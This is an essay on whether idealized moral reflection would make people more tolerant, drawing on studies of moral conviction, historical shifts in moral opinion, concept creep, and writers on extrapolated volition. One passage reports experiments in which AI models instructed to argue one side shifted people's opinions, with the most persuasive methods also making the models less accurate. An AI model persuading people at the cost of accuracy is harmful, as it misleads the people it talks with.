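AI models can argue with thousands of people separately, and they know more facts than most canvassers. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which later models have long since surpassed. The model responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. A later experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories also made some people who disliked Jews view them more favourably. Correcting a false story can apparently reduce hostility that is based on it.

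Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online conversation and had an AI model suggest more polite or understanding ways to phrase what some of them were about to write. The suggestions improved the conversations and made people more willing to grant their opponents the right to hold and argue for their views. Participants' opinions on gun control did not change, so the result is close to toleration in Forst's sense.

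Neither result shows that talking with an AI makes people tolerant in general. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with models instructed to argue for one side of a political question. The models shifted opinions towards the assigned side, most effectively when their messages were full of factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A model would presumably have some success whether it was instructed to defend the siblings or to condemn them.

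### Moral conviction

Attitudes are much harder to negotiate over when people hold them as moral convictions. The psychologist Linda Skitka measures moral conviction by asking people how far their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, and treats it as separate from how extreme, certain or important the position is. In 2005, she, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis reported that people with stronger moral convictions were less willing to have someone who disagreed as a neighbour or friend, and sat further away from a person they believed disagreed with them. Groups discussing a disputed issue on which members had strong moral convictions showed less goodwill and had trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it. Timothy Ryan (2017) found that people who see an issue in moral terms also oppose compromise on it and think less of politicians who compromise.

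The 2022 review of tolerance research cites Skitka's finding that people regard their moral convictions as absolute and universal. Someone with a moral conviction that sex between siblings is wrong would therefore think it wrong in every community, including ones he will never visit.

Moral conviction also helps people stand up for victims. Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka (2012) put students who opposed torture into what seemed to be a group that supported it. Those with stronger moral convictions conformed less. An abolitionist growing up among slave-owners would need the same stubbornness, and a process that weakened it would make him more tolerant of slavery.

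Vivid knowledge can create moral conviction. Wisneski and Skitka (2017) showed some people photographs of aborted fetuses, and their attitudes to abortion became more strongly moral than those of people who saw other pictures. Disgust, rather than beliefs about harm, accounted for the change. Hare expected full imagination to make people weigh everyone's preferences, but these photographs seem to have made people readier to treat abortion as a matter of right and wrong. They did so through disgust, an emotion that its critics want reflection to weaken.

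### Does reflection make people humbler?

Perhaps reflection would have a gentler effect, because people who think carefully learn how often they are wrong. Philosophers and psychologists use "intellectual humility" to mean an accurate sense of one's own intellectual limits. Most of them think a humble person can still have firm convictions. In *Is Intellectual Humility Compatible with Political Conviction?*, Hannon and Kidd (2024) agree that this is possible in principle, but they describe three ways in which humility may weaken conviction.

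Humble people seek out opponents, and the political scientist Diana Mutz found that having friends with different views makes people more tolerant but less likely to take part in politics. They may have become unsure of their opinions, or they may hold them as strongly as ever and keep quiet to avoid a quarrel. Mutz thinks avoiding quarrels matters more. If she is right, an outsider who lived among sibling couples might object just as much but say less about it. Participants in America in One Room became more engaged, which suggests that a well-run discussion can avoid the drop in participation.

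Humble people may also find it easier to empathize with their opponents. Olivia Bailey argues that it is hard to keep seeing things from another person's perspective without coming to regard it as at least partly appropriate. Hannon and Kidd answer that a reaction can be intelligible without being appropriate. One can see why a colleague lost her temper and still think she shouldn't have. By the same reasoning, an outsider could understand why a master fears losing his servants, and what his family would suffer, without thinking any better of servitude.

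The third way is the most persuasive. Most people don't know enough to judge complicated political questions, so if they had an accurate sense of what they know, they should have little confidence in their opinions. Hannon and Kidd add an argument from Hrishikesh Joshi. Americans' opinions on abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage tend to come in two sets, though the questions are largely unrelated. It would be strange if one side had happened to get them all right, so anyone who holds a complete set has reason to suspect that he picked up some of his opinions from the people around him.

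This argument applies more strongly to plans than to simple moral judgments. A humble outsider should be unsure whether an embargo would free the servants or starve them, which is a more complicated question than whether it is wrong to hold people in inherited servitude. In the illustrative sum, humility would mostly raise r, the reasons for restraint, and leave the objection to servitude nearly intact. It could weaken the objection to the siblings more if the outsider noticed that he had adopted it, along with a dozen other opinions, from the people around him.

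Evidence is mixed on whether humbler people have weaker convictions. Hannon and Kidd cite studies by Adam Hodge, Shauna Bowes and their colleagues in which people with more humility about politics had weaker political commitments or were less certain of their beliefs. Tenelle Porter and Karina Schumann found no difference in the strength of political views. Dolan (2025), in *People with strong political beliefs can still be intellectually humble, study finds*, describes a newer study that also found no meaningful relationship. All of these studies compare people at one time, so they can't show what would happen to someone's convictions if they became humbler.

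An open mind doesn't guarantee tolerance, either. Cardiff University's *Rallying the troops versus quieting the indignation* summarizes a study in which open-minded people were more intolerant than others of conventional groups, such as business people. Openness made them friendlier mainly to groups whose outlook resembled theirs.

Stanford GSB's *In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* reports experiments by Mohamed Hussein and S. Christian Wheeler in which people thought less of a member of their own party who was willing to listen to someone from the other party, largely because they believed its members were immoral.

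### From hours of talk to idealized people

The shift of 0.08 standard deviations after doorstep conversations and the Dutch average of 3.44 are weak evidence of what the same people would think after a thousand years of good conversation. Participants in these studies talked for minutes, or at most a few days. They were tired, had reputations to protect and knew a small fraction of the relevant facts. Nearly all were discussing groups and policies in their own country, and none had to consider a distant community that asked nothing of them.

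The causes of these results may be a better guide to idealized reflection than their size, because some of the causes depend on limits that idealization would remove. If groups polarize because they hear a one-sided selection of arguments, people who had heard every argument would not polarize for that reason. If they polarize because each member wants to look as committed as the others, more information won't stop them, and growing up farther together might make it worse. Yudkowsky would have the AI leave out influences that people would reject on reflection, and many people would probably reject this desire to look committed, though someone who admires loyalty to his community might want to keep it.

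Threat is a similar case. The Russians in Gibson's study stayed intolerant of groups that frightened them, and an extrapolated person with nothing to fear from the siblings would lose that motive. Losing it would not remove a moral conviction that their relationship is wrong, since fear need not have produced that conviction. The experiments on moral conviction were too short to show whether such a conviction would wear away over centuries of argument, and their participants had seldom heard their opponents' best case.

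## Which moral objections have faded over time and which have grown

Societies have argued about how to live for centuries, far longer than the minutes or days of argument that canvassers and discussion groups can give people. In that time people learned more facts, met more foreigners and heard more of their opponents' reasons, all of which idealized reflection is supposed to supply. They also grew richer, lost wars, came under new governments and copied their neighbours. History is therefore some evidence of what reflection does, but we can't separate the effects of reflection from the effects of these other changes.

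### Fewer prohibitions, more victims

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), list ten types of moral progress. One is proper demoralization, in which people rightly stop regarding a practice as wrong. Their examples include lending money at interest, masturbation, premarital sex, same-sex relations and interracial marriage. Another is proper moralization, in which people rightly come to condemn what they used to accept, such as foot-binding, duelling, marital rape, or burning cats for public entertainment, as in sixteenth-century Paris. The book deals mostly with a third type, the inclusion of people and animals whose interests had counted for little or nothing.

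Someone who went through all three changes would object less to what consenting adults do together and more to what people do to those who haven't consented. If reflection has the same effects, objections to the siblings should fade and objections to hereditary servitude should grow. These are separate changes, since permitting loans at interest brings nobody new into the moral circle. Buchanan and Powell add that excluding something from the circle can also be progress, as when people stop sacrificing the living to protect a sacred object that has no interests.

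A lot depends on the word "proper". Devlin would probably have described the acceptance of same-sex relationships as decay, so a list of such changes can't persuade someone like him that reflection leads to improvement. It would be more useful to know whether the objections that faded shared a feature that people could recognize without first deciding which changes were good.

### Why some positions gain ground

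In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) look for the common feature in the arguments people can give. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals, and in surveys nearly everyone considers them relevant. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its ideals, and they persuade conservatives much more than liberals. According to *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, almost nobody gives more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than to harm, fairness and liberty.

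A position has an "argument advantage" if arguments from harm, fairness and liberty support it better than they support the opposite position. Suppose that half of 1,000 liberals and half of 1,000 conservatives hold such a position, and that everyone hears an argument from one randomly chosen person. With invented numbers, the process works like this:

1. Of the 500 liberals who reject the position, 250 meet someone who holds it. A fifth of them change their minds, so 50 join.
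2. Of the 500 liberals who hold it, 250 meet an opponent. The opponent's reasons appeal to them less, so only a tenth change their minds and 25 leave.
3. Conservatives find the arguments on both sides equally good, so 50 join and 50 leave.
4. In the next round, slightly more people are arguing for the position than against it, because there are now 525 liberals on its side. About 51 conservatives join and 49 leave.

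Liberals change their opinions first and conservatives follow, although neither group has changed its basic values. Opinion changes faster when the advantage is larger or when there are more liberals.

Nobody in this process has to learn a new fact or notice a contradiction. The arguments stay the same, and the position wins because of who finds them relevant. If some people cared only about purity, and everyone else cared equally about purity and harm, the same process would move opinion the other way. So even a perfect fit between the model and the polls would show only that arguments drive moral change, not that the better arguments win.

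### How well the model fits

In 2019 Strimling, Irina Vartanova, Fredrik Jansson and Eriksson compared argument advantages with 44 years of American polls on 74 moral issues. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) reports that support from arguments about harm, fairness and liberty explained more than half of the variation in how fast opinion changed, while support from arguments about loyalty, authority and purity explained little. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* gives the example of same-sex marriage, where supporters appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

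*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) tested whether the model could have forecast the polls. It used polls up to 2010 to estimate how popular 63 opinions would be in 2018, with a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. Extending each opinion's past trend would have given an error of about 5.3 points, and assuming no change would have given about 6.7. The test wasn't completely blind, because people rated the arguments after 2010.

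The global test covered 33 opinions in 94 societies. To measure argument advantage, Strimling and colleagues had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate how well each kind of argument supported each side. The American and Greek ratings agreed almost perfectly. An opinion's argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with its change in popularity, so it accounts for about 40% of the variation in that change.

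The table shows some of the clearest successes and failures. Argument advantage runs from −1 to 1. A change of 1.90 means that the ratio of people who hold the opinion to people who reject it was multiplied by 1.9 in ten years, enough to raise support from 20% to about 32%.

| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade | Predicted direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 0.57 | ×1.90 | Yes |
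| Divorce can be justified | 0.44 | ×1.43 | Yes |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | 0.23 | ×1.70 | Yes |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | ×0.68 | Yes |
| Adultery can be justified | 0.07 | ×0.78 | No |
| Parents can be justified in beating children | −0.28 | ×1.15 | No |
| Legal immigrants should have citizens' rights | 0.47 | ×0.79 | No |

Nineteen of the 33 opinions moved in the predicted direction. Most of the others barely moved, or concerned questions on which the arguments are nearly balanced. The prediction clearly failed for three opinions. Support fell for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, acceptance of beating children rose, and slightly fewer people thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration made people worry about consequences not covered by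 the moral arguments.

All three failures concern protecting someone vulnerable, whereas most of the successes concern letting people live as they like. The global surveys are therefore good evidence that objections based on purity and authority have been fading, but much weaker evidence that objections based on harm have been growing. The figures for beating children come from only 35 countries, and in some countries a question was asked only twice, so that result may be partly noise. Acceptance of the death penalty has fallen in the United States and Britain, as the model would predict.

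Jansson and Strimling also tested the model's underlying assumption. They asked 375 people about nine issues before and after showing them a short argument. For instance, some people read that banning same-sex marriage is discrimination, while others read that stable relationships are the foundation of a stable society. Arguments about harm and fairness moved both liberals and conservatives, and arguments about loyalty, authority and purity moved conservatives. But an earlier experiment had found that liberals also responded to language about loyalty and purity when it supported a liberal position.

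The surveys include no question about incest. People who defend the siblings appeal to liberty, and many who condemn them appeal to harm, as most of Royzman's students did. If neither side has much of an advantage, the model predicts slow change or none. The objection would fade faster if people came to believe that nobody was hurt. In the servitude case, arguments from harm, fairness and liberty all favor the servants.

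### Crying, flirting and arguing

The evidence of new objections is clearer in ordinary manners. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys from 2000–03 and 2023–24 in 22 societies. People rated how appropriate it was to do twelve things, such as singing, eating or swearing, in ten settings, such as a funeral, a library or a job interview.

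Overall, norms loosened, but they tightened for the behaviour people consider most vulgar or inconsiderate. Crying became more acceptable in every society, and listening to music on headphones in all but one. Flirting became more acceptable in only four societies and arguing in only three. Both can have an unwilling target, so the change resembles Buchanan and Powell's example of people coming to condemn unwanted advances at work.

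Some of these changes probably have little to do with argument. Eriksson and colleagues found that people consider common behaviour much more appropriate than rare behaviour. Hardly anyone needs a moral argument to accept headphones on a bus, for example, when half the passengers are wearing them.

### Whose speech Americans tolerate

Since the 1970s, the General Social Survey has regularly asked a large sample of American adults whether unpopular people should be free to give a speech, teach at a college or have their book in the local library. Average tolerance has risen for decades. Heterodox Academy, an association that promotes open debate in universities, asks whether people have become more tolerant in general or have only changed their attitudes to the particular groups in the survey. For example, fewer Americans feared communists as the Cold War ended. Someone who lets a communist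 speak because he no longer minds communism is indifferent rather than tolerant in Forst's sense.

*The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* (Chong, Citrin and Levy 2022) tracks tolerance of different groups separately. Until about 1990, tolerance rose at similar rates for leftists, for people who wanted the army to run the country and for people who believed that black people are inferior. Tolerance of racists then stopped rising, and by the early 2000s it was falling, while tolerance of the others continued to grow. On a scale from 0 to 1, tolerance of racists in 2018 was 0.17 lower than tolerance of advocates of military rule and 0.20 lower than tolerance of communists and atheists.

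Tolerance of racist speech fell most among the groups that used to be the most tolerant. Among Americans born before the baby boom, college graduates scored about 0.20 higher than other people on tolerance of such speech. Among millennials and younger people, graduates are no more tolerant of it than anyone else. Liberals also used to be more tolerant of it than conservatives, but no longer are. People who support racial equality used to be more tolerant of racist speech than those who don't, but in younger generations they are less tolerant.

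Young people, graduates and liberals still tolerate communists and militarists more readily than other Americans do, so they have not simply become less tolerant. They seem to give more weight to the people racist speech targets (a larger w in the illustrative sum), and so object more strongly to the speech. The American Civil Liberties Union moved in this direction too. In 1978 it defended the right of neo-Nazis to march in Skokie, a town with many Holocaust survivors. In 2017 it defended the right of white nationalists to rally in Charlottesville, but after the rally turned deadly, an internal memo proposed that in future it also weigh how speech affects marginalized groups.

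It's uncertain how much of this change came from reflection. Chong, Citrin and Levy did not test whether arguments against hate speech changed anybody's mind. They found that attitudes hardly changed within generations, so nearly all of the change came from younger people replacing older ones. People who grew up with a different rule have not necessarily thought harder about it. *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* also describes efforts on the right to restrict other kinds of speech, by banning books about alternative lifestyles and controlling what schools and universities teach.

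### Are countries moving apart?

Objections have also faded much faster in some countries than in others. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) used the World Values Survey to follow 40 values in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022, and found that 27 of them had diverged. The seven that diverged most were attitudes to homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the belief that children should learn obedience. The spread between countries grew by 141% for homosexuality and 94% for prostitution. Most of these attitudes concern how other adults live, so they are similar to those that matter in the siblings' case.

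Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Divergence is consistent with the global pattern that Strimling and colleagues found, partly in the same surveys, because opinion can move in the same direction at different speeds. They found that it moved faster in societies that rely more on arguments from harm and fairness. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two countries accept divorce, and the odds of acceptance grow 2.46-fold per decade in one country and 1.35-fold in the other. After 30 years, 86% accept it in the faster country and 51% in the slower. After 60 years the figures are 99% and 72%, and the gap has begun to close because almost everyone in the faster country already accepts divorce.

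Divergence might therefore be a stage on the way to agreement. It was strongest in the earlier waves of the survey and levelled off in the last three. The newer surveys of everyday behaviour, from 2023–24, show a similar pattern of change in all 22 societies. But different speeds of change can't explain all of the divergence. On the seven values that diverged most, averages in Africa and Asia stayed about the same while averages on other continents became more permissive, and on obedience Pakistan moved in the opposite direction from Australia. Neighbouring countries also became more alike, which suggests that people partly absorb the values of their region.

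### Concepts that widen

Objections can multiply even when nobody has found a new reason to object. In 2018 David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when they were warned or offered money to be consistent. In a similar experiment, people judged whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people began to reject ones they would have approved before.

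Levari and colleagues use the term "prevalence-induced concept change" for the tendency to broaden a concept as instances of it become rarer. Suppose an outsider objects to the harshest tenth of the communities he hears about. At first, these are the communities that keep hereditary servants. Once servitude has died out, they may be communities that bind apprentices for seven years, and later those where employers demand too much overtime. He will still object to a tenth of communities even as they all become gentler, and he may sincerely believe that nothing has improved.

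Applying a stricter standard is sometimes sensible once worse problems are gone. A hospital should treat a broken wrist as urgent on a night without heart attacks, but a radiologist shouldn't start seeing tumours in healthy tissue because she hasn't found one lately. A society that has ended servitude may have time to address lesser wrongs, which were wrong all along. The outsider who now objects to long apprenticeships is mistaken only if he thinks they are as bad as servitude was, or forgets that he used to accept them.

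The psychologist Nick Haslam described a related process in 2016 and called it "concept creep". He argued that psychologists have stretched concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. Bullying, for instance, once meant repeated cruelty among schoolchildren, but now also includes mistreatment among colleagues. Haslam thought that a wider concept can bring help to people whose suffering nobody had recognized, but can also lead people to treat ordinary unpleasantness as an injury.

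A wider concept may be a better one. Buchanan and Powell, taking an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, count the concept of sexual harassment as moral progress because it let victims say what was wrong with how others had treated them. Before the concept existed, a woman whose boss kept touching her could complain that he was rude or that she was unhappy, but neither word described the wrong.

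To tell improvement from creep, one can ask whether the new cases share the feature that made the old ones wrong. A debt that a worker can never repay traps him much as an inherited obligation does, so it makes sense to call it servitude. Someone who applies the word to any job with a notice period overlooks why servitude is wrong. The same question applies to describing the siblings' relationship as abuse. If neither has pressured the other, someone who calls it abuse is presenting disgust as an accusation of harm without identifying anyone who was harmed.

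### Reflection, wealth, conformity and power

Forethought's essay on moral convergence, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, describes a moral objection that grew largely because of government pressure. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church in the nineteenth century. The American government put intense pressure on the church to abandon it, and in 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that plural marriage should end. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval followed the pressure, though surveys from before and after the change might have suggested that they had rethought their views on marriage.

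This history doesn't refute the objection to polygamy. A Mormon who knows it may still think that polygamy is bad for wives, or for young men who can't find a wife. Britain also used pressure, including its navy, to spread the objection to slavery, but that objection doesn't depend on force.

Forethought gives three explanations for the spread of liberal values that don't require anyone to have found better reasons:

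- **Accident:** If China had industrialized first, modern values might be less individualistic. If Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian.
- **Economics:** Societies with liberal and egalitarian views may do better in an industrial or post-industrial economy. The advantage could disappear when human labour no longer has economic value.
- **Conformity:** Countries that trade with one another and want to avoid war have reason to adopt similar values, or at least to profess them.

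The essay also warns against judging the past by present values. People today learned their values from the side that won, so they naturally see the changes that led to those values as progress. They also tend to overlook what has become worse by their own standards. Someone who counts animal suffering would have to weigh the end of public cat-burning against factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and was killing over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. Whatever drove earlier progress may not work for these animals, because they can't protest, strike and organize as women and enslaved people could.

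Buchanan and Powell separate changes that merely make things better from changes that people bring about through moral thought and feeling. In 212 the emperor Caracalla gave Roman citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire, perhaps to raise more taxes and recruit more soldiers. European homicide rates have fallen about fiftyfold since 1450, and the early decline may have happened because kings punished killers and merchants wanted customers. Neither change is good evidence about reflection, although many people have since come to believe sincerely that killing strangers is wrong.

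Wealth is harder to separate from reflection. People who grow up in safety tend to rely more on arguments from harm and fairness, so prosperity may influence which arguments they find convincing. But prosperity doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Income per person in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

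Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that is likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions, and they expect it to erode if harsh conditions return. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they also insist that there is no uniform tendency towards progress, even in inclusion.

The best historical evidence about reflection comes from people who changed their minds when money, law and public opinion all favoured the old view, not from the millions who followed once the new view was safe. Buchanan and Powell think that moral appeals explain part of the abolitionists' success against rich and determined opponents. In the 1950s, the people who wanted Britain to stop prosecuting homosexuals were also arguing against the law and most of the public. But thoughtful minorities have also argued their way to objections that later generations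 found appalling. In the early twentieth century many educated reformers in America and Europe concluded that "unfit" people should not have children, and several governments sterilized people against their will.

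## Why people who reflect well might end up further apart

Abolitionists and eugenicists both reasoned their way to views that most people around them did not share. The eugenicists got much of their biology wrong, so better information might have stopped some of them. But people who make no mistakes might still end up disagreeing. In Forethought's essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill say it is unlikely that most people with power, in reasonably good conditions, would arrive at the correct view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

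On one view, only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so two people who agree about almost everything could each think that the other's ideal future wastes nearly all of that value. People need much less agreement to leave one another alone than to endorse each other's ideal futures.

### Agreeing for different reasons

People with very different moral outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get whatever they want can both campaign for hospitals. With much better technology, each could pursue their own ultimate goal directly. The first might want to put people into permanent bliss with hardly any desires left, but the second would think those people had lost nearly everything.

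People who share an objection could split up in the same way, without any of them changing their values. Some oppose hereditary servitude because the servants suffer, some because the servants want to leave, and some because nobody should be born to serve. All three complaints apply to ordinary servitude, so its opponents never have to find out which one they care about. But Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that people will be able to create digital minds that enjoy serving and never complain. Opponents who cared only about suffering would have no objection to this. Those who think nobody should be born to serve might find it worse than the old servitude, because these servants could not even want to be free.

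Pressure to conform hides other differences. People with unusual moral views have more trouble finding friends and business partners, so they have reason to keep quiet. They may also come to believe what they profess, as the Mormons seem to have done about polygamy. If idealized reflection removed this pressure, some people might admit that they had never seen anything wrong with the siblings' relationship, and others that they felt a contempt for foreigners they had been ashamed to express.

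### A long walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so present agreement is weak evidence of where people would end up after much more. They picture reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction. Two people who start from the same spot can end up at most twenty metres apart if they each walk ten metres, but up to two hundred miles apart if they each walk a hundred miles.

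A simple model shows the effect of this assumption. Suppose two people start with the same view, marked 0 on a line, and each step of reflection moves each person one unit left or right at random. After n steps, the typical gap between them is √(2n), which is about 14 units after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that before each step, something draws both people 2% of the way back towards 0. The typical gap then levels off at about 7 units, however long they go on reflecting.

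So in this model, a weak pull towards a common point matters more than the length of the walk. Facts exert such a pull on beliefs about harm. If an outsider drifts into thinking that the siblings are making each other miserable, he can find out whether they are. It is less clear what would correct someone who drifts into thinking that family roles matter more than love. Hearing the same arguments might keep people together, but only if the arguments affect them in similar ways. People could also be pulled towards different points, such as the ideals of two religions, and then more reflection would bring each of them closer to their own ideal.

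Moorhouse and MacAskill expect technology to give people's views more room to diverge. Some people may stay human while others enhance their bodies or copy their minds into computers and alter them, and each may rely on a differently trained AI adviser. These advisers could correct many errors. But people may choose advisers that share their outlook, as politicians do, and ask how to put it into practice rather than whether it is right. They may also ignore the advice. For example, someone buying a birthday present for his partner may suspect that after long reflection he would see no reason to favour his partner over a stranger, but buy the present anyway.

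### Everyday agreement and distant ideals

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that the two parts of Yudkowsky's proposal, coherence and extrapolation, work against each other. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian may all treat their neighbours in much the same way, and their ideology would hardly help you predict whether they are rude or kind. It is a better guide to how they vote and where they give money, and best of all to how they would redesign the universe if they could. Armstrong thinks one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others, and quite possibly for the person who imagined it. "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes," he writes. He would rather find out what people's present wishes have in common and extrapolate only that.

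Scott Alexander makes a similar point by comparing moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) quotes in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines go the same way. After that, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, most moral systems agree about stealing from the poor because people built them to fit such familiar cases, but they give very different answers about cases that nobody had in mind.

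Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that the AI would begin by giving people accurate expectations about what would happen. They would then judge particular situations that somebody would live in, and abstract ideology would have much less influence. He admitted that he had not worked this out explicitly in 2004 and was still unsure how to balance people's stated principles against their urges.

His answer is promising for the siblings. A man who would leave such couples out of his ideal world might picture one couple arguing about whose turn it is to cook and find nothing he wants to stop. His answer also fits the objection to servitude, which usually gets stronger when people picture a particular servant. But vivid details can also arouse disgust, as the photographs of aborted fetuses did. And someone who believes a divine law governs family life may say he never based his objection on the couple's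 daily life.

Armstrong's terms for everyday and abstract thinking, "near mode" and "far mode", come from construal level theory, which has done badly in recent tests. But his argument relies only on the observation that people with different ideologies can live similar lives while wanting very different worlds. Another participant answered that cooperation has increased over history, so extrapolating people first should make agreement easier. Armstrong replied that CEV is an algorithm, not a continuation of historical trends.

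### If there is no moral truth, and if there is

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and anti-realists deny it. Whether or not realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge, but their reasons differ in the two cases.

Many anti-realists would say that the right thing for a person to do is what an idealized version of that person would prefer. Different people's idealized versions might agree if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but anyone who doubts that there are objective moral truths has little reason to believe such a way exists. People would have to choose how to settle contradictions in their views, how much to trust their first intuitions, which arguments to accept, and how much they were willing to change.

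Suppose two outsiders both feel sure that sex between siblings is wrong and believe that adults may do anything that harms nobody. Both then learn that the siblings are harming nobody. One of them trusts firm intuitions more than general principles, so he adds an exception to the principle and keeps his objection. The other prefers simple principles, so she gives up her objection. They now know the same facts and both hold consistent views, but they disagree about the siblings. They still agree about the servants, because in that case the intuition and the principle support the same conclusion. How a person chooses to reflect therefore matters most where their intuitions and principles conflict, as they often do over victimless acts.

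Two people who both became utilitarians and cared only about pleasure would still have to decide which of countless possible experiences is best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too vague to lead both utilitarians to the same answer. That seems right, but their example requires extraordinary precision. Human preferences may be too vague to identify the best possible experience but still clear enough for nearly everyone to agree that people should not inherit a duty to work for their parents' masters.

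If moral realism is true, reflection could draw people toward the truth rather than leave them on a random walk. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people would then be more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs. But they expect the correct morality to seem strange, even alien, and to require things that people don't want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether believing that an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it does, people who like their lives may avoid learning the truth; otherwise, they may learn it and carry on as before. For example, masters could sincerely come to believe that servitude is wrong but still keep their servants, much as many ethics professors eat meat even though they object to it.

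Convergence would not necessarily make people more tolerant either, although those who hope for it usually have a particular view in mind. If the correct view condemned sexual relationships between siblings, reflection would lead people who had never thought of the objection to adopt it.

### When difference leads to horror

Whether a disagreement leads to indifference or horror depends largely on what each side thinks is happening to the people involved. The table compares four kinds of disagreement that might survive reflection.

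| What people disagree about | How one side sees the other's community | Likely attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Which pleasures they want for themselves | People with odd tastes | Indifference |
| Which kind of good life should be most common | A harmless waste of an opportunity | Regret, and rivalry over anything unclaimed |
| Whether an act without victims can be wrong | Wrongdoing that the other side cannot see | Objection from one side only |
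| Who counts as a victim, and of what | Cruelty that the other side calls normal | Horror, sometimes on both sides |

The siblings belong mainly in the third row. Some people object to them, while others think there is nothing to discuss and may end up objecting to the first group's meddling. The servants belong in the fourth row. People can horrify each other even when all of them are trying to be good, so none of these cases requires anyone like the ideally coherent Caligula, who wants other people to suffer.

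Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote partly to illustrate his ideas about the nature of morality, is about this kind of horror. In its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human spaceship meets a species of crystalline aliens who may have a hundred children and eat all but one of them. The children can already talk, and they protest as they die. The aliens' word for "good" means "to eat children". The practice began when tribes could not feed all their young. The aliens could now limit themselves to one birth, but they have decided not to because they regard the sacrifice as the central truth of life.

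These aliens love their children, have science and literature, and no longer fight wars between tribes. Some of their stories explain why no species could learn to cooperate without eating its young. In others, the heroes must exterminate monsters that let all their children live. When a member of the human crew suggests persuading the aliens that they are wrong, the officer responsible for the crew's sanity doubts that persuasion works that way. The ship's psychologist adds that success might be worse than failure, because the aliens have no idea of forgiveness and would hunt one another to extinction if they came to see eating children as a crime.

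A third, more powerful species, the Super Happy People, then arrives. They feel other beings' pain as their own and have abolished pain among themselves, so they are appalled that humans let their children suffer. As a compromise, they propose to alter all three species. Humans would lose the ability to feel pain and start eating babies that were not yet conscious. In one ending, the humans give in. In the ending that Yudkowsky labelled the true one, the crew destroys a star to cut off the route to Earth, killing fifteen billion people.

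Many readers preferred the other ending, in which the Super Happy People shape the future. All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis* includes the argument that the Super Happy People have friends, make things and keep discovering the universe, so this future need not be as empty as critics of a painless life fear.

Yudkowsky gave each species a different evolutionary history, so we can't infer from the story how far human beings would diverge. Its most useful suggestion is that wider sympathy may not lead people to leave one another alone, even if it makes them interfere more gently. The Super Happy People are the kindest of the three species and also the most determined to change the others, because they cannot ignore anyone's pain.

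### What people want when they can have anything

People might quarrel less in a future where everyone was much richer. Nobody would need to fight over food or land, and people who could not stand each other could live far apart. Buchanan and Powell's idea that inclusive morality is a luxury good also gives some reason for hope.

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine a related argument, that wealth will make people more altruistic. Each additional house adds less to a person's life than the one before. The value of helping others doesn't diminish in the same way, since saving a thousand people is about a thousand times as good as saving one. As people get richer, they should therefore spend a growing share of their money on others.

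Suppose that when a man has spent c units on himself, the next unit is worth 100/c to him, while every unit he spends on a moral ideal is worth 1. He will spend only on himself until he has spent 100. With an income of 50, he gives the ideal nothing. With 110, he gives it 10 (about 9%), and with 10,000, he gives it 9,900 (99%). His values are the same throughout, but a moral preference too weak to affect his spending at a low income determines nearly all of it at a high one.

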